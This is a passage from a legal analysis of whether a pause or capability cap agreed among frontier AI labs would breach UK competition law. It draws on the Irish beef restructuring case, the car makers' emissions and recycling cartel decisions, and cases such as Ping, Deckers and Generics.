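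A court still considers what an agreement is for. In the same paragraph, the Court said that judges must look closely at an agreement's wording and at "the objectives which it is intended to attain". They look for those objectives mainly in the terms and their context, and the parties' sincerity doesn't change what the terms are designed to do. Trstenjak reasoned that rational companies expect the natural results of their agreement and so intend them at least to some extent. She also thought that courts could consider the parties' intentions, as the Court later confirmed in the French bank card case. A memo showing that the parties wanted to keep rivals out could therefore be used against them, though proof of good intentions would not be enough to clear them.

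The Court found that the beef plan aimed to raise the profitability of processors with more than 90% of the market, by concentrating the industry and eliminating almost 75% of its excess capacity. Without the agreement, the processors could have improved their profits only by competing harder or merging. The agreement let them avoid doing either and share the cost of concentrating the market. The Court said this conflicted "patently" with the principle that each business must decide independently how to act on the market.

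The Court also objected to the €11 levy, which BIDS described as the price of taking over the goers' customers. The Court accepted that description but thought the levy would discourage some stayers from exceeding their usual volume, and so freeze their production. Trstenjak calculated that a stayer that had already reached its usual share would pay €9 a head more than a rival that had not, even when the two were competing for the same business.

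The limits on plants and land were a restriction of competition for a different reason. Taking over an existing plant would have been much cheaper for a newcomer than building one, so the Court concluded that the processors obviously meant the limits to discourage new entry.

BIDS also made an argument that matters for AI, that companies "limit production" only if total output in the market falls. The Court did not decide what those words mean, because the treaty's list of forbidden agreements is only illustrative. Trstenjak did interpret them, and thought it enough that one company limits or stops its own production. She gave the example of a market with two suppliers and a lot of spare capacity. If one closed by agreement with the other and total output stayed the same, BIDS would have to say that the agreement had no restrictive object, even though it left customers with a monopoly.

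The European Commission (2008) welcomed the judgment as confirmation that agreements between competitors to restrict capacity or production are hardcore restrictions, its term for the most serious kind. That is slightly broader than the Court's holding that an agreement "with features such as those" of the BIDS contract restricts competition by object.

In the later bank card case, the EU's General Court compared the card charges to the beef scheme, but the Court of Justice rejected the comparison. It said that the beef processors had set out to change the structure of the market by encouraging competitors to withdraw, and that nobody had shown that the banks had tried to do this. The Court also adopted a narrow reading of the object category, which BIDS had sought without success in 2008, but it still treated the beef scheme as belonging in that category.

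### The return to Ireland

Back in Ireland, both sides accepted that only the exemption was still in dispute. In *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd and Another* (2009), the Supreme Court of Ireland sent that question to the High Court. Mr Justice Kearns, who was fairly sympathetic to the processors, said that the scheme was far removed from more objectionable cartel practices and that BIDS had been open with the Authority throughout. BIDS would not have to prove the exact size of the benefits if the High Court was satisfied that consumers would receive a fair share of them.

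The judges framed the indispensability test differently. Kearns thought a court could regard the restrictive clauses as indispensable if reducing capacity was a valid objective. Mr Justice Fennelly, who agreed with sending the case back, said the clauses had to be indispensable to the objectives that justify an exemption, such as better production or technical progress. The Competition Authority's *Notice on Agreements to Reduce Capacity* (2011) follows Fennelly. On that reading, developers defending a pause would have to show that they needed the pause itself to produce the benefits they claimed, not just that they needed each clause to make the pause work.

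BIDS did not carry out its plan during the case, so according to the Competition Authority it would have had to justify the cut on the facts at the time of the final hearing, years after McKinsey had studied the industry. The European Commission intervened in 2010 because companies across Europe were using the economic downturn to defend similar agreements. *Beef Industry Development Society Investigation* (2011), a case summary on the website of the CCPC, the Authority's successor, notes that the Commission had intervened in a national court in this way only three times before.

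In January 2011, before the High Court could rule, BIDS withdrew its claim for exemption and agreed to pay a substantial contribution to the Authority's costs. In The Irish Times' *Competition Authority wins long battle with beef society*, Stanley Wong of the Authority said the case proved that a plan by competitors to restructure their industry "is likely to be found to be illegal". The ruling that the beef plan restricted competition by object supports that, but no court decided whether the plan's benefits could have justified it. McKechnie had said in 2006 that BIDS had not proved that consumers would get a fair share of the benefits, but the Supreme Court wanted the High Court to examine the exemption more fully.

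The Commission had exempted two capacity cuts, one by makers of synthetic fibres in 1984 and one by Dutch brick makers in 1994. In both cases the overcapacity was structural, meaning it was likely to last. The Competition Authority argued in its notice that these decisions no longer reflected the Commission's approach, partly because they contained little economic analysis. Under section 60A, a UK court must have regard to the two decisions but need not follow them. The Irish judgments and the Authority's notice do not bind it either, though it might find their reasoning useful.

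### A limit on training compute

Suppose four frontier labs agree that, for one year, none will train a model with more than a fixed amount of computing power. No judge in the beef case considered anything like this, so the comparison that follows is an inference from the judgment.

The labs' best argument from the beef judgment is probably that all four of them would hold back but stay in business under the compute limit, whereas the beef plan would have had some companies leave the market for good while others carried on. The labs could argue that customers would have as many suppliers at the end of the year as at the beginning. A UK court should treat this difference as relevant, because the withdrawal of competitors was central to the beef judgment and the Court relied on it again when it distinguished the bank card case. UK government guidance also includes protecting the structure of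 the market among the purposes of the Chapter I prohibition.

The levy of €11 a head makes the argument weaker. Companies that stayed in the industry had to pay it, and the European Court of Justice objected that it would discourage them from growing. A compute limit is stricter because a lab couldn't exceed it by paying a fee. An agreement would most resemble the Irish scheme if it tied each lab's limit to the size of its own last training run, which would tend to preserve the labs' current ranking. A single ceiling for everyone would hold back the leaders first and give smaller labs time to catch up. A court would also have to consider the purpose of any ceiling, since the French bank card charges also discouraged some banks from growing and the Court still did not find a restriction by object.

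No lab has to pay another under the compute limit, and each bears its own costs, such as lost revenue from a delayed model. Trstenjak described the beef arrangement as "buying off" competition. That description would not fit four labs that all accept the same limit without compensation. It would fit if the richest lab paid a struggling rival to give up training large models, or offered it cheap access to the richer lab's models in return. However, a lack of payment removes only one sign of a restrictive object. Competitors can give up their independence without payment, and each lab would benefit from the others' promises to hold back.

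The labs could also return to large training runs easily because they would still have their chips and staff, whereas the goers would have had no plants. Companies outside the agreement could keep training models of any size if they could get the chips.

A safety agreement between labs does little good if an outsider trains the dangerous model instead. The labs might therefore want to promise not to rent or sell spare computing capacity to anyone who had not signed. Such a clause would closely resemble the beef processors' restrictions on land and equipment, which the European Court of Justice held to be restrictive by object in their own right. A clause that let the labs sell to outsiders who met a published safety standard would be easier to defend, although the judgment does not settle whether it would be lawful.

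The limit's one-year duration would help the labs less. BIDS pointed to the time limits on its restrictions, but the Court held that these did not cast doubt on the anticompetitive object and might, at most, count towards an exemption. The labs could reply that the beef plan would have left a more concentrated market after every time limit had expired, while a compute limit would leave the same labs free to compete again. That distinction is fair, but it depends more on the structure of the market than on the length of the pause. A year may also be a long time for a product that improves as quickly as AI.

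Sales of existing models might continue as normal or even grow, because labs could use some of the chips freed from training to serve customers. An Irish slaughterhouse closed under the BIDS plan had no comparable use. But BIDS had also said that output would not fall and prices would not rise, and it still lost. Trstenjak explained that a processor with idle capacity has a reason to cut prices to win more business, so removing that capacity removes some of the pressure to compete, even if total beef output stays the same.

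The pressure in AI is a little different, because a lab that expects a rival to soon train a much better model has a reason to improve its own products now. An agreement that postpones the rival's model weakens that reason, while customers can keep using the models they have. Trstenjak said that the prohibition protects competition to supply innovative products as well as low prices, and she linked this to agreements that restrict investment. The beef case contains nothing more on this, and the car makers' emissions case is a closer match for limits on product improvement.

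Cheaper access to existing models would probably count as a benefit to weigh under section 9. In Trstenjak's view, the economic context matters at the object stage only if it casts doubt on whether the agreement restricts competition at all, for example because the parties do not really compete or the agreement opens up a market. She treated the processors' economies of scale as a matter for exemption. After *Budapest Bank*, however, a court should at least consider serious evidence that an agreement has mixed effects on competition before classifying it as a restriction by object.

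The labs would also say that their purpose is different. The beef processors were trying to rescue their own profits, while an AI safety agreement would be meant to protect people outside the companies from cyberattacks or a loss of control. This is a large moral difference, but if it concerns only why the labs signed, it carries no weight at the object stage under the judgment, because the Court was already willing to assume that the processors meant no harm.

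The labs would do better to rely on the agreement's terms. The Court could see from the processors' contract that they expected their benefits to come from higher profitability in a more concentrated industry. The terms of a compute limit would show a different objective if the limit ended once outside evaluators had approved certain safeguards, but not if it ran until the labs chose to lift it. Even a limit tied to safeguards works by delaying what competitors develop, though, and the Court held that an agreement can have a restrictive object even if it also has a legitimate aim. In a separate line of cases about lawyers and sport, courts have considered whether some public aims can take an agreement outside the prohibition altogether.

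The Irish Government had helped to commission the study, a minister's task force had urged the industry to act, and Enterprise Ireland, a state agency, had assisted the negotiations. Trstenjak said that paying for the study and calling on the industry to act on it did not amount to state compulsion. AI labs would be in much the same position if a UK minister praised a pause, or even chaired the meeting at which they agreed to it, unless Parliament or the government also changed the law.

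The labs would then have to argue the safety benefits under section 9, just as the Court told the processors to argue the benefits of their agreement under Article 81(3). This might be harder for the labs, because BIDS had estimated savings that could, in theory, have made beef cheaper for buyers. The Competition Authority, following the Commission's guidelines, took "consumers" to mean direct and indirect users of the products the agreement covers. Many of the people an AI pause would make safer are also AI users, but some are not, and the labs would need to explain how far a court could count the benefit to non-users.

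## Car makers who agreed not to outdo each other

A capability cap would mainly restrict how good a product could be, whereas the Irish beef processors agreed to cut their production capacity. The closest decided cases on restricting quality involve car makers. In 2021 the European Commission fined German manufacturers for coordinating on equipment that cleans diesel exhaust. In 2025 the CMA fined manufacturers for agreeing, among other things, not to advertise that their cars were more recyclable than the law required. Neither authority relied on a rise in car prices.

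The idea behind both cases goes back at least to January 1969, when the US Justice Department sued the four largest American car makers and their trade association in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back the development and installation of smog-control equipment. The companies settled in October through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. They admitted nothing, so the case is not a precedent.

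### Diesel exhaust no cleaner than the law required

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Many diesel cars remove them by selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which injects a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. Injecting more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better but empties the tank sooner, unless the manufacturer fits a bigger one. According to Auto Express' *EU accuses BMW, Daimler and VW of emissions collusion*, owners probably liked refilling less often, but using less AdBlue made the exhaust dirtier.

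Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, met regularly to discuss this technology. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter to the companies from the head of its competition department, summarises what they did wrong between June 2009 and October 2014. They coordinated the size of AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills, and exchanged information about how much AdBlue they assumed a car would use on average.

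Together these limit how clean a car's exhaust can be, though none of them is a measure of clean exhaust. A car's average use of AdBlue is the size of its tank divided by the distance between refills. To take invented figures, if every maker fits a 16-litre tank and promises 16,000 km between refills, no car can use more than one litre per 1,000 km on average. To inject more, a maker would have to depart from the common tank size or range.

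According to the Commission's press release, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*, the companies avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required, which the Commission called "over-fulfilment", although the technology to do so was available. EUbusiness reported the Commission's reasoning that exhaust cleaning and refill range matter to customers, and that the companies had removed the uncertainty about what each would do beyond the legal minimum. The Commission classified this as a restriction by object in the form of a limitation of technical development. Article 101(1)(b) of the EU treaty and section 2(2)(b) of the Competition Act mention such limitations in much the same words.

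The law limited emissions but left each manufacturer free to do better than the limits, and the companies' coordination removed much of their reason to do so. The case was not about whether the cars met the limits, and nobody had to prove that any particular car would have been cleaner without the coordination.

In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, BMW Group said that it had designed its tanks and ranges to be well above what was agreed, with two tanks in most of its vehicles, and that the Commission had recognised this. BMW still paid a fine. Under UK law too, a company cannot escape liability by showing that it cheated on the agreement. A lab that signed a compute limit and then secretly exceeded it could still infringe the prohibition.

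The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, for a total of €875,189,000. Daimler had told the Commission about the cartel and avoided a fine of around €727 million, according to Autovista24's *Emissions-cartel manufacturers fined by European Commission*. The Commission also gave every company a reduction because this was its first cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development. Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case* puts that reduction at 20%.

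In its original 2019 charges, the Commission also accused the companies of delaying the introduction of particle filters in new petrol cars between 2009 and 2014. This allegation was the most like an AI pause, because it concerned when a finished technology would reach the market. The Commission dropped it for insufficient evidence (Reed Smith, *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers*, 2021). The final decision therefore deals with how good the cleaning equipment would be, and does not classify an agreement that only delays a product.

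The duty in section 60A to have regard to Commission decisions does not cover this one, because it came about six months after the 2020 cut-off. The Commission could still decide the case in relation to the UK because it had opened proceedings in 2018. That affects whom the decision bound, but not how much weight its reasoning carries in a later UK case. The companies settled, so no EU court appears to have tested whether limiting over-fulfilment is harmful enough to be a restriction by object.

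### Technical cooperation that the Commission left alone

Much of what the car makers did together was not a problem. In the same letter, the competition department listed eight kinds of cooperation that it saw no reason to investigate further:

| What the makers did together | Main reason for leaving it alone |
|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for AdBlue dosing | Each maker set the dosing data for its own models |
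| Focused joint development on liquid SCR systems | Each stayed free to develop and sell other cleaning technologies |
| Standardised the neck of the AdBlue tank | Drivers could use any bottle or pump, which saved money |
| Wrote joint requirements for SCR parts | These set minimum quality, and each maker could demand more |
| Discussed quality standards for AdBlue | Suppliers could offer one product for all the cars |
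| Discussed warnings that AdBlue was running low | Buyers did not seem to choose cars on this basis |
| Discussed a refill network | Drivers needed one, and the makers shared demand data only in anonymous, combined form |
| Prepared a common position on future emissions laws | They could try to influence legislation but not coordinate their conduct in the market |

The joint requirements for parts are probably the most useful example for AI developers. Each maker promised to meet a minimum quality and could exceed it. Labs could similarly agree on a minimum level of security for model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and still compete to be more secure. They could also build shared testing software, as long as each decided for itself what to train and release. The example in the second row would help labs that wanted to work together on one safety technique, but only if each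 could still pursue others.

The last row fits much of what the labs did in 2026, when they asked governments for rules. Under that protection, labs may work out a joint position on a law that would cap training compute, but may not start observing the cap together while they wait for the law.

The letter has even less authority than the decision. The department said that it was giving its own views, not a Commission decision, and a choice not to investigate is weaker than a ruling that something is lawful. But the letter is unusually specific about how a regulator distinguished sharing technology from limiting it.

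### Recyclability above 85%

The UK case concerned end-of-life vehicles, meaning cars and small vans that have become waste. EU rules that the UK had adopted required at least 85% of a new vehicle to be recyclable and at least 95% to be recoverable, a broader measure that also counts material burned for energy. Manufacturers had to publish information about how recyclable and recoverable their vehicles were, and they could exceed the minimums and advertise that they had.

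The car makers agreed not to outdo each other on recycling. The CMA's decision, *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025), traces the agreement to meetings of ACEA, the European car makers' trade association, on 29 May 2002. A participant reminded the others that "according to the agreed industry position recycling is no competitive issue". From June 2007 the agreement also covered advertising the percentage or mass of recycled material in new cars, although Renault, which regarded this as a selling point, got an exception. The agreement lasted until September 2017.

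The manufacturers were partly worried about regulators. A note of a meeting that Opel's staff attended advised producers not to exceed the targets, in case the authorities raised them. If a calculation came out too high, they were to "recalculate it so that it stays round the required 85%". At a meeting in 2005, participants noted that if one company showed off excellent figures, all of them might face stricter rules. The minutes also recorded that their models easily exceeded both targets.

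The companies also policed one another. In a September 2005 email exchange about whether Mercedes-Benz had broken the "gentleman agreement", an Opel employee replied that he had not seen any competitor claim 88%, 97% or 103%, so "we are in line". In 2007 the manufacturers wrote the policy into the ELV Charta, under which they were to avoid a "competitive race" in publishing such data. ACEA considered formally approving it in 2010 but did not, because of possible antitrust problems.

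The CMA found a restriction by object, which it called an advertising restriction. It said that, unlike the Commission in the emissions case, it was not finding a restriction on the characteristics of the cars. Under the agreement, a manufacturer could make a car as recyclable as it liked but couldn't use the extra recyclability to win customers.

That was enough because, in the CMA's view, recyclability was at least a potential reason to choose one car over another. The agreement could have stopped it from becoming a more important reason and reduced the manufacturers' incentives to invest in exceeding the targets. Some manufacturers submitted evidence that they had kept innovating, but the CMA did not assess it because it had already found a restrictive object. The CMA could respond the same way to labs that agreed on a cap and submitted evidence that research had continued.

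The CMA said in its press release, *Car industry settles competition law case*, that buyers had been unable to compare the cars' environmental credentials fully. Renault, quoted in Parkers' *Car makers fined for scrap cartel*, replied that the practices "do not financially harm consumers". That may well be true of the advertising agreement, but the infringement did not depend on financial harm.

The AI equivalent of the advertising agreement would be for labs to keep improving their models but agree not to publish scores on tests of, say, hacking ability, because such scores encourage rivals to race. A security company might well choose a model by its hacking score, and an agreement to hide those scores would then be close to what the car makers did. Keeping attack instructions secret would be different, since customers don't choose a chatbot by comparing them.

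### The recyclers and the trade bodies

Manufacturers also had to make sure owners could have worthless old cars recycled free of charge. In the UK they did this through two companies that contracted with networks of recycling sites. From April 2004 to May 2018, manufacturers agreed not to pay these companies or the sites a fee for each car.

Some manufacturers thought it was fair to pay recyclers nothing, because recyclers could make money from scrap metal and used parts. The CMA accepted that without the agreement the price might sometimes have been zero, or the recyclers might even have paid the manufacturers, but each manufacturer had to decide its terms alone. The CMA treated the arrangement as a buyers' cartel, in which customers fix the price they will pay a supplier, and applied section 2(2)(a) on price-fixing rather than section 2(2)(b).

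Price-fixing is a much more familiar category than a technical limit, so the comparison with AI has to be cautious. But if a lab argued that it would have delayed a model even without an agreement, the recycling case suggests that this would not be a complete answer, because the lab's rivals gain from knowing in advance that it will delay.

Two trade bodies were involved in both agreements. ACEA hosted and chaired meetings and intervened when manufacturers broke the rules, while the UK's Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT) settled a few disputes. The CMA treated their conduct as decisions by associations of undertakings, and fined ACEA £114,000 and the SMMT £46,800, although neither sells cars. In its parallel case about the rest of the EU, the Commission fined ACEA another €500,000 as a "facilitator" of the cartel (Euronews, 2025). An AI industry body that kept the text of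 a cap and reminded members to observe it would take a similar risk.

Staying quiet was also risky. In April 2004 a Ford employee emailed several manufacturers about the industry's position on not paying recyclers. Toyota was not yet a member of ACEA, but the CMA dated Toyota's participation from that email because Toyota had received it and had not publicly distanced itself. The CMA also had evidence of Toyota's later involvement. A lab that receives a message describing "our common position" on release dates would still be wise to object in writing.

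### Fines, and the weight of a settled case

The fines in the UK came to £77,688,917. Ford paid the most, about £18.5 million, and Mercedes-Benz paid nothing because it had reported the conduct. The penalties for the advertising agreement give a rough idea of how seriously the CMA takes a restraint on non-price competition. The CMA starts calculating a fine by taking a percentage of the company's sales in the affected market. It usually uses 21% to 30% for the most serious infringements, but it used 14% for this agreement.

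The CMA did not set the starting percentage above 14% because the agreement covered only a few characteristics of a car, other characteristics probably influenced buyers more, and manufacturers had limited room to compete above 85% and 95%. The factors it counted in favour of a higher percentage were the importance of cars to the public, the manufacturers' combined share of about 65% of UK sales, and the agreement's duration of more than 15 years. The starting percentage is a poor guide to the final fine. Fourteen per cent of Volkswagen's relevant UK sales was more than £1.1 billion, but its fine for the advertising agreement was £13.5 million.

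A frontier lab would struggle to rely on those three reasons. A capability cap would restrict one of the main things labs compete on, and one that many customers care about a great deal. Capability also has no upper limit, like 100% recyclability, that would keep the lost competition small. If a cap did infringe the prohibition, these points would support a higher starting percentage than the car makers received.

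The investigation also led to a ruling that the CMA can demand information from companies abroad, so it can send formal requests to the headquarters of American labs. BMW and Volkswagen had challenged this power and won in the High Court and the Competition Appeal Tribunal, but the Court of Appeal reversed that result in January 2024. The CMA later settled BMW's appeal to the Supreme Court, reducing BMW's penalty for not answering to zero, and Volkswagen withdrew its own appeal. The Court of Appeal's judgment therefore stands.

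The infringement decision has less authority. All the parties except Mercedes-Benz settled a week after the CMA sent them its draft charges, admitting the infringements and giving up their right to appeal. Mercedes-Benz had immunity and little reason to fight. No tribunal has examined the CMA's reasoning, and a court deciding an AI case would not have to follow it. The decision is best read as good evidence of how the CMA would approach a similar agreement. The CMA supported its conclusion by citing the Commission's emissions decision, which it had no duty to consider.

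### A limit on quantity or on technical development?

A capability cap is more like the emissions agreement than the beef processors' cut in capacity. The car manufacturers could sell as many diesel cars as they liked but coordinated on how thoroughly the equipment would clean the exhaust. Under a cap, a lab could still sell its existing models without limit.

The form of the cap matters a little. A limit on training compute restricts development itself, whereas an agreement not to release models above a certain capability level lets the labs keep developing them but keeps them from customers. The release limit partly resembles an output restriction, because each lab withholds a product it could sell. But customers would probably experience it as a limit on quality, since they could still buy as much of the older model as they wanted.

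None of this makes much difference under section 2(2)(b), which lists limits on production and limits on technical development without ranking them. A lab could not escape the paragraph by proving that a cap is one kind of limit rather than the other. Showing that total use of AI had gone up would not help either, because that would not answer a complaint about technical development.

The difference matters more when a court decides whether the agreement restricts competition by object. *Budapest Bank* makes past experience important to that decision, and courts and regulators have far more experience with agreements to limit output than with agreements to limit improvements.

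In the recycling decision, the CMA lists agreements to "limit or control production, technical development or investment" among those the EU courts have found restrictive by object. The judgment it cites for this, *ONP* (2014), was about a French pharmacists' body that had fixed minimum prices for medical tests and held back the growth of groups of laboratories. That conduct is quite different from an agreement about what a product can do. The emissions decision is much closer to such an agreement, but the Commission treated the case as new enough to justify lower fines.

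Under the CMA's guidance on environmental agreements, an agreement is likely to be a restriction by object if it limits competitors' ability or incentive to innovate to meet or exceed a sustainability goal. Its general guidance on agreements between competitors takes a similar approach to a common understanding not to sell products that exceed legal requirements. Guidance is no substitute for the experience that a court would look for, but given these positions, the CMA is unlikely to regard technical development as a less important form of competition.

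There is also a good argument that the type of limit should not matter, because rivals compete on price, quantity and quality alike. If customers choose between models mainly on ability, an agreement to cap it could harm competition more than a modest agreement on quantity. A UK court could accept this argument without much case law behind it. On the present authorities, though, a lab has a better chance of avoiding the object category with a limit on technical development than with an ordinary output restriction. That is an inference from how few decisions there are, and another contested case could change it.

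### When the improvement is said to be dangerous

The car makers held back cleaner air and better information about recycling, which the public had reason to want. A capability cap would hold back AI systems that its supporters think could help criminals attack computer networks or could escape human control. On its face this is a large difference, and a lab would certainly rely on it.

It does not appear in the main steps of the Commission's reasoning. The Commission asked whether exhaust cleaning and refill range mattered to customers, and whether the companies had removed uncertainty about how far each would go. If a court asked the same questions about a capability cap, the answer to both would be yes, because customers pay for more capable models and each lab would know that its rivals were staying below the cap.

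The emissions decision is also hard to explain as simply protecting buyers, because most of the benefit of cleaner exhaust goes to the public, including people who don't own a car, while fewer refills suited the owners. The Commission did not excuse the agreement because of that benefit to owners. If buyers' convenience could not justify dirtier air at the object stage, a lab might ask why the wishes of AI buyers should count for so much when other people bear the danger. The likely reply is that the Commission was protecting each company's freedom to offer a better product, rather than weighing gains against losses, and that a cap removes that freedom too.

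The recycling case supports the same conclusion, perhaps more strongly, because the value of the suppressed information was doubtful. A Ford employee told the CMA that recyclability figures could mislead customers, since all vehicles are in theory 99% to 100% recyclable. A Mitsubishi employee said that a higher figure would reflect a different method of calculation, not a better car. Someone within ACEA also proposed arguing that using more recycled material was not necessarily good for the environment. The CMA found a restriction by object without deciding whether any of these claims was right.

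A rule based on whether the lost improvement was good for society would also be hard to limit, because many companies could say that the world would be better with less of what they sell. If two tobacco companies agreed to charge more for cigarettes, fewer people would smoke, but the agreement would still be price-fixing.

But public benefit did play some part in these cases. When it announced the emissions fines, the Commission said competition to reduce car pollution was essential to Europe's environmental goals. Paulic, in *European Commission fines 15 car manufacturers and ACEA EUR458 million*, quotes the Commission's concern that the recycling agreement could lower the pressure on companies "to go beyond legal requirements". The CMA thought more investment in recycling might have been in the wider public interest. Its environmental guidance is about agreements that hold back progress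 towards a sustainability goal, and more capable AI is not such a goal.

In both cases, lawmakers also wanted the improvements that the car makers agreed to limit. EU law set minimum standards for emissions and recyclability, and required governments to encourage the use of more recycled material. Parliament has passed no comparable law to encourage more capable AI models. A lab could therefore argue that the authorities' experience covers only agreements that suppress improvements the law was meant to promote. *Budapest Bank* gives that argument some support because it focuses on specific experience.

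The argument is weaker than it sounds for a cap on general ability. The skill that lets a model break into a network also lets it find and repair the network's weaknesses, and a model that is better at both is probably better at ordinary programming. A general cap would limit all three, so the labs could not claim to be giving up only something harmful. They would have a better case if they limited one hazardous ability and kept competing on everything else.

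The labs could also set a minimum for safety instead of a maximum for ability, by agreeing that nobody will release a model until it passes a stated security test. This would be much like the joint requirements for SCR parts, and labs could compete to pass the test first or by the widest margin. But a court should look at how the agreement works in practice, not at what the labs call it. If they know that no large model can pass the test for the next two years, they have agreed on a maximum for that period.

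The reasoning in the two decisions does not seem to depend on whether the suppressed improvement was good for the public. But whether it was good does affect how confidently a court can treat these cases as experience of agreements like AI pauses or capability caps, and so whether it should find a restriction by object without examining effects. The decisions give no guidance on whether avoiding a danger could justify an exemption. No party to the UK case gave the CMA evidence that its agreement met the section 9 conditions, and the car makers would have found it hard to argue that cleaner exhaust or a higher recycling figure was dangerous.

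## Golf clubs, lawyers and sport: when a legitimate aim counts

AI labs defending a pause or a capability cap would say that the models they held back were dangerous. They would want a court to consider this before it reached exemption, where the burden of proof shifts to them. The case law gives them three arguments they could try. The first is that safety is the agreement's real objective. The second is that preventing an AI disaster benefits competition, which makes it doubtful that the agreement restricts competition by object. The third is that the prohibition does not cover rules necessary for a legitimate public aim, as the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has held for some rules of lawyers' and sports bodies.

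### What an agreement aims at, and why the parties signed it

Courts identify an agreement's objectives mainly by asking what its terms would achieve in the market if everyone kept to them. The parties' private motive is a separate matter, and a good motive did not help the beef processors. Lord Justice Green explained how objectives and motive are related in the Court of Appeal's *Deckers UK Limited v Up & Running (UK) Limited* (2026).

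Deckers supplies HOKA running shoes. Up & Running, a retailer, wanted to sell surplus stock from the Covid period at a discount on a website that did not carry its name. Deckers refused permission and later ended the supply contract. The Competition Appeal Tribunal found that Deckers had wanted to protect its dealer network but also to prevent discounting. It held that a term restricts competition by object if its only plausible aim is to restrict competition.

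The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling. Green said that a court must examine an agreement's content, objectives, legal context and economic context, and that the Tribunal had treated the objective as the whole test. Judges may consider evidence of what the parties privately intended, but that intent does not determine the agreement's objective. An agreement that could not do enough harm is not restrictive by object, even if the parties wanted to restrict competition. If it could do enough harm, the lack of such an intention is no defence. One batch of old shoes could not do enough harm in a market where about ten suppliers shared roughly 70% of sales.

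Amodei's remark about slowing down without losing commercial advantage could be evidence against the labs, but it would not prove a restrictive object by itself, and sincere internal memos about catastrophic risk would not disprove one. A judge would pay more attention to whether the terms fit the stated aim. Suppose the labs say they fear losing control of a model, but their cap covers only models released to customers and lets each lab keep training and using stronger ones internally. That cap would greatly limit what customers can buy while doing little to reduce the danger the labs describe. It would make more sense if the labs were worried about customers misusing the models.

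Green also accepted that courts need different amounts of evidence for different agreements. A court may need little beyond the basic facts when a few large rivals collude in a market that is hard to enter, and much more when a supplier restricts its dealers in a crowded market. An agreement between frontier labs is much closer to the first situation, so the reasoning in *Deckers* helps them more than the result. The labs could still cite his warning that courts should apply the object category strictly. He reasoned that a mistaken finding can stop useful agreements, while harmful ones outside the category can still be caught through their effects.

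### Ping and the ban on online sales

The golf club maker Ping lost its competition case even though its aim was legitimate and nobody thought it was a pretence. Ping sells through about 1,200 authorised UK dealers and wants every customer to have a custom fitting, in which a fitter measures the golfer, analyses their swing and recommends a club. A fitting takes 30 to 90 minutes and cannot be done online. Ping therefore banned its dealers from selling its clubs on their websites, although they could advertise the clubs and their prices there. No other manufacturer in the UK had such a ban. In 2017 the CMA found that the ban restricted competition by object and fined Ping £1.45 million.

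The CMA accepted that promoting custom fitting was Ping's genuine aim and, in principle, a legitimate one. But it gave that aim no weight when it classified the ban, because the aim did not make the ban less restrictive.

The CMA then considered, under "objective justification", whether the ban was proportionate. It asked whether the ban was suitable for promoting custom fitting, whether something less restrictive would do, and whether the burden was out of proportion to the benefit. It found that the ban did little to increase fittings and that Ping could instead require dealers to put a clear notice on their websites, offer live chat, or ask customers to tick a box confirming that they understood the benefits of a fitting.

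Ping appealed to the Competition Appeal Tribunal in *Ping Europe Limited v Competition and Markets Authority* (2018), arguing that an agreement with a plausible pro-competitive reason cannot restrict competition by object. The Tribunal said this was inconsistent with the beef ruling, since a plan to make an industry more efficient is plausibly pro-competitive too.

However, the Tribunal thought that the CMA had made a legal error by examining proportionality before it had established a restriction. Weighing an agreement's advantages against its disadvantages belonged at the exemption stage, and the CMA's approach could leave little to decide there. The Tribunal still upheld the finding of a restriction by object, because the ban kept dealers from competing online for customers outside their own areas and made prices harder to compare. It reduced the fine by £200,000.

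The Tribunal did examine proportionality later in its judgment and agreed with the CMA that the alternatives would have worked. The share of Ping customers who had a custom fitting was only 5 to 15 percentage points above the average for other brands, and something other than the ban might have explained the gap.

Ping lost again in the Court of Appeal in *Ping Europe Ltd v Competition and Markets Authority* (2020), but Lady Justice Rose was less sure that the CMA had made an error. She pointed to *Pierre Fabre* (2011), about a French cosmetics company that required a pharmacist to be present at every sale, which ruled out online sales. The CJEU had said that such a ban restricts competition by object if it is "not objectively justified". The advocate general had considered public health and safety arguments when discussing the ban's object, and rejected them because the products gave no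 grounds for concern.

Rose concluded that there was "as yet no bright line" between deciding whether an agreement is justified, whether it restricts competition by object, and whether it qualifies for exemption. She said drawing one was a task for the EU courts. The UK left the EU ten days later, and UK courts now have to draw the line themselves or decide cases without one.

The labs can cite the Court of Appeal's uncertainty to get their safety evidence considered at the object stage. If the health argument in *Pierre Fabre* failed because cosmetics were not dangerous enough, they can reply that frontier models are dangerous enough. The *Ping* judgment also helps them because it set a higher standard of proof than the Tribunal had used. As Green later explained in *Deckers*, an agreement must reveal a sufficient degree of harm, and a realistic possibility of harm is not enough.

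Even if the safety evidence were considered, the labs could still lose. The CMA and the Tribunal both examined whether Ping's ban was proportionate, and both decided against it. That ban was a restriction between a supplier and its dealers, which courts generally treat less severely than one between competitors. The labs would face similar questions about alternatives, such as whether a common security test, outside evaluation or a gradual release would reduce the danger enough without a general pause.

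The labs would have a better answer than Ping did, at least for some dangers, because a website notice can protect a golfer who reads it but not people harmed by a model they have never used. The labs would still need evidence that a pause reduces the risk more than the alternatives do, which is hard to measure for an event that has not happened.

### Whether preventing a disaster benefits competition

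In *Generics (UK) v CMA* (2020), a case about payments that kept cheaper versions of an antidepressant off the market, the CJEU accepted that benefits to competition can matter when a court decides whether an agreement restricts competition by object. The benefits must be relevant, intrinsic to the agreement and sufficiently significant, and may then create a reasonable doubt about whether the agreement is harmful enough to belong in the object category. Section 60A applies to this January 2020 judgment.

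The Court of Appeal in *Deckers* described the exercise slightly differently, saying that courts must weigh harm to competition against any pro-competitive effects the parties raise. The difference could matter to a lab because, under *Generics*, it could avoid the object category by raising a reasonable doubt, even if it could not show that the benefits outweighed the harm. Both versions allow more consideration of such benefits than the Tribunal did in *Ping*, where it said that arguments about countervailing benefits belonged under exemption.

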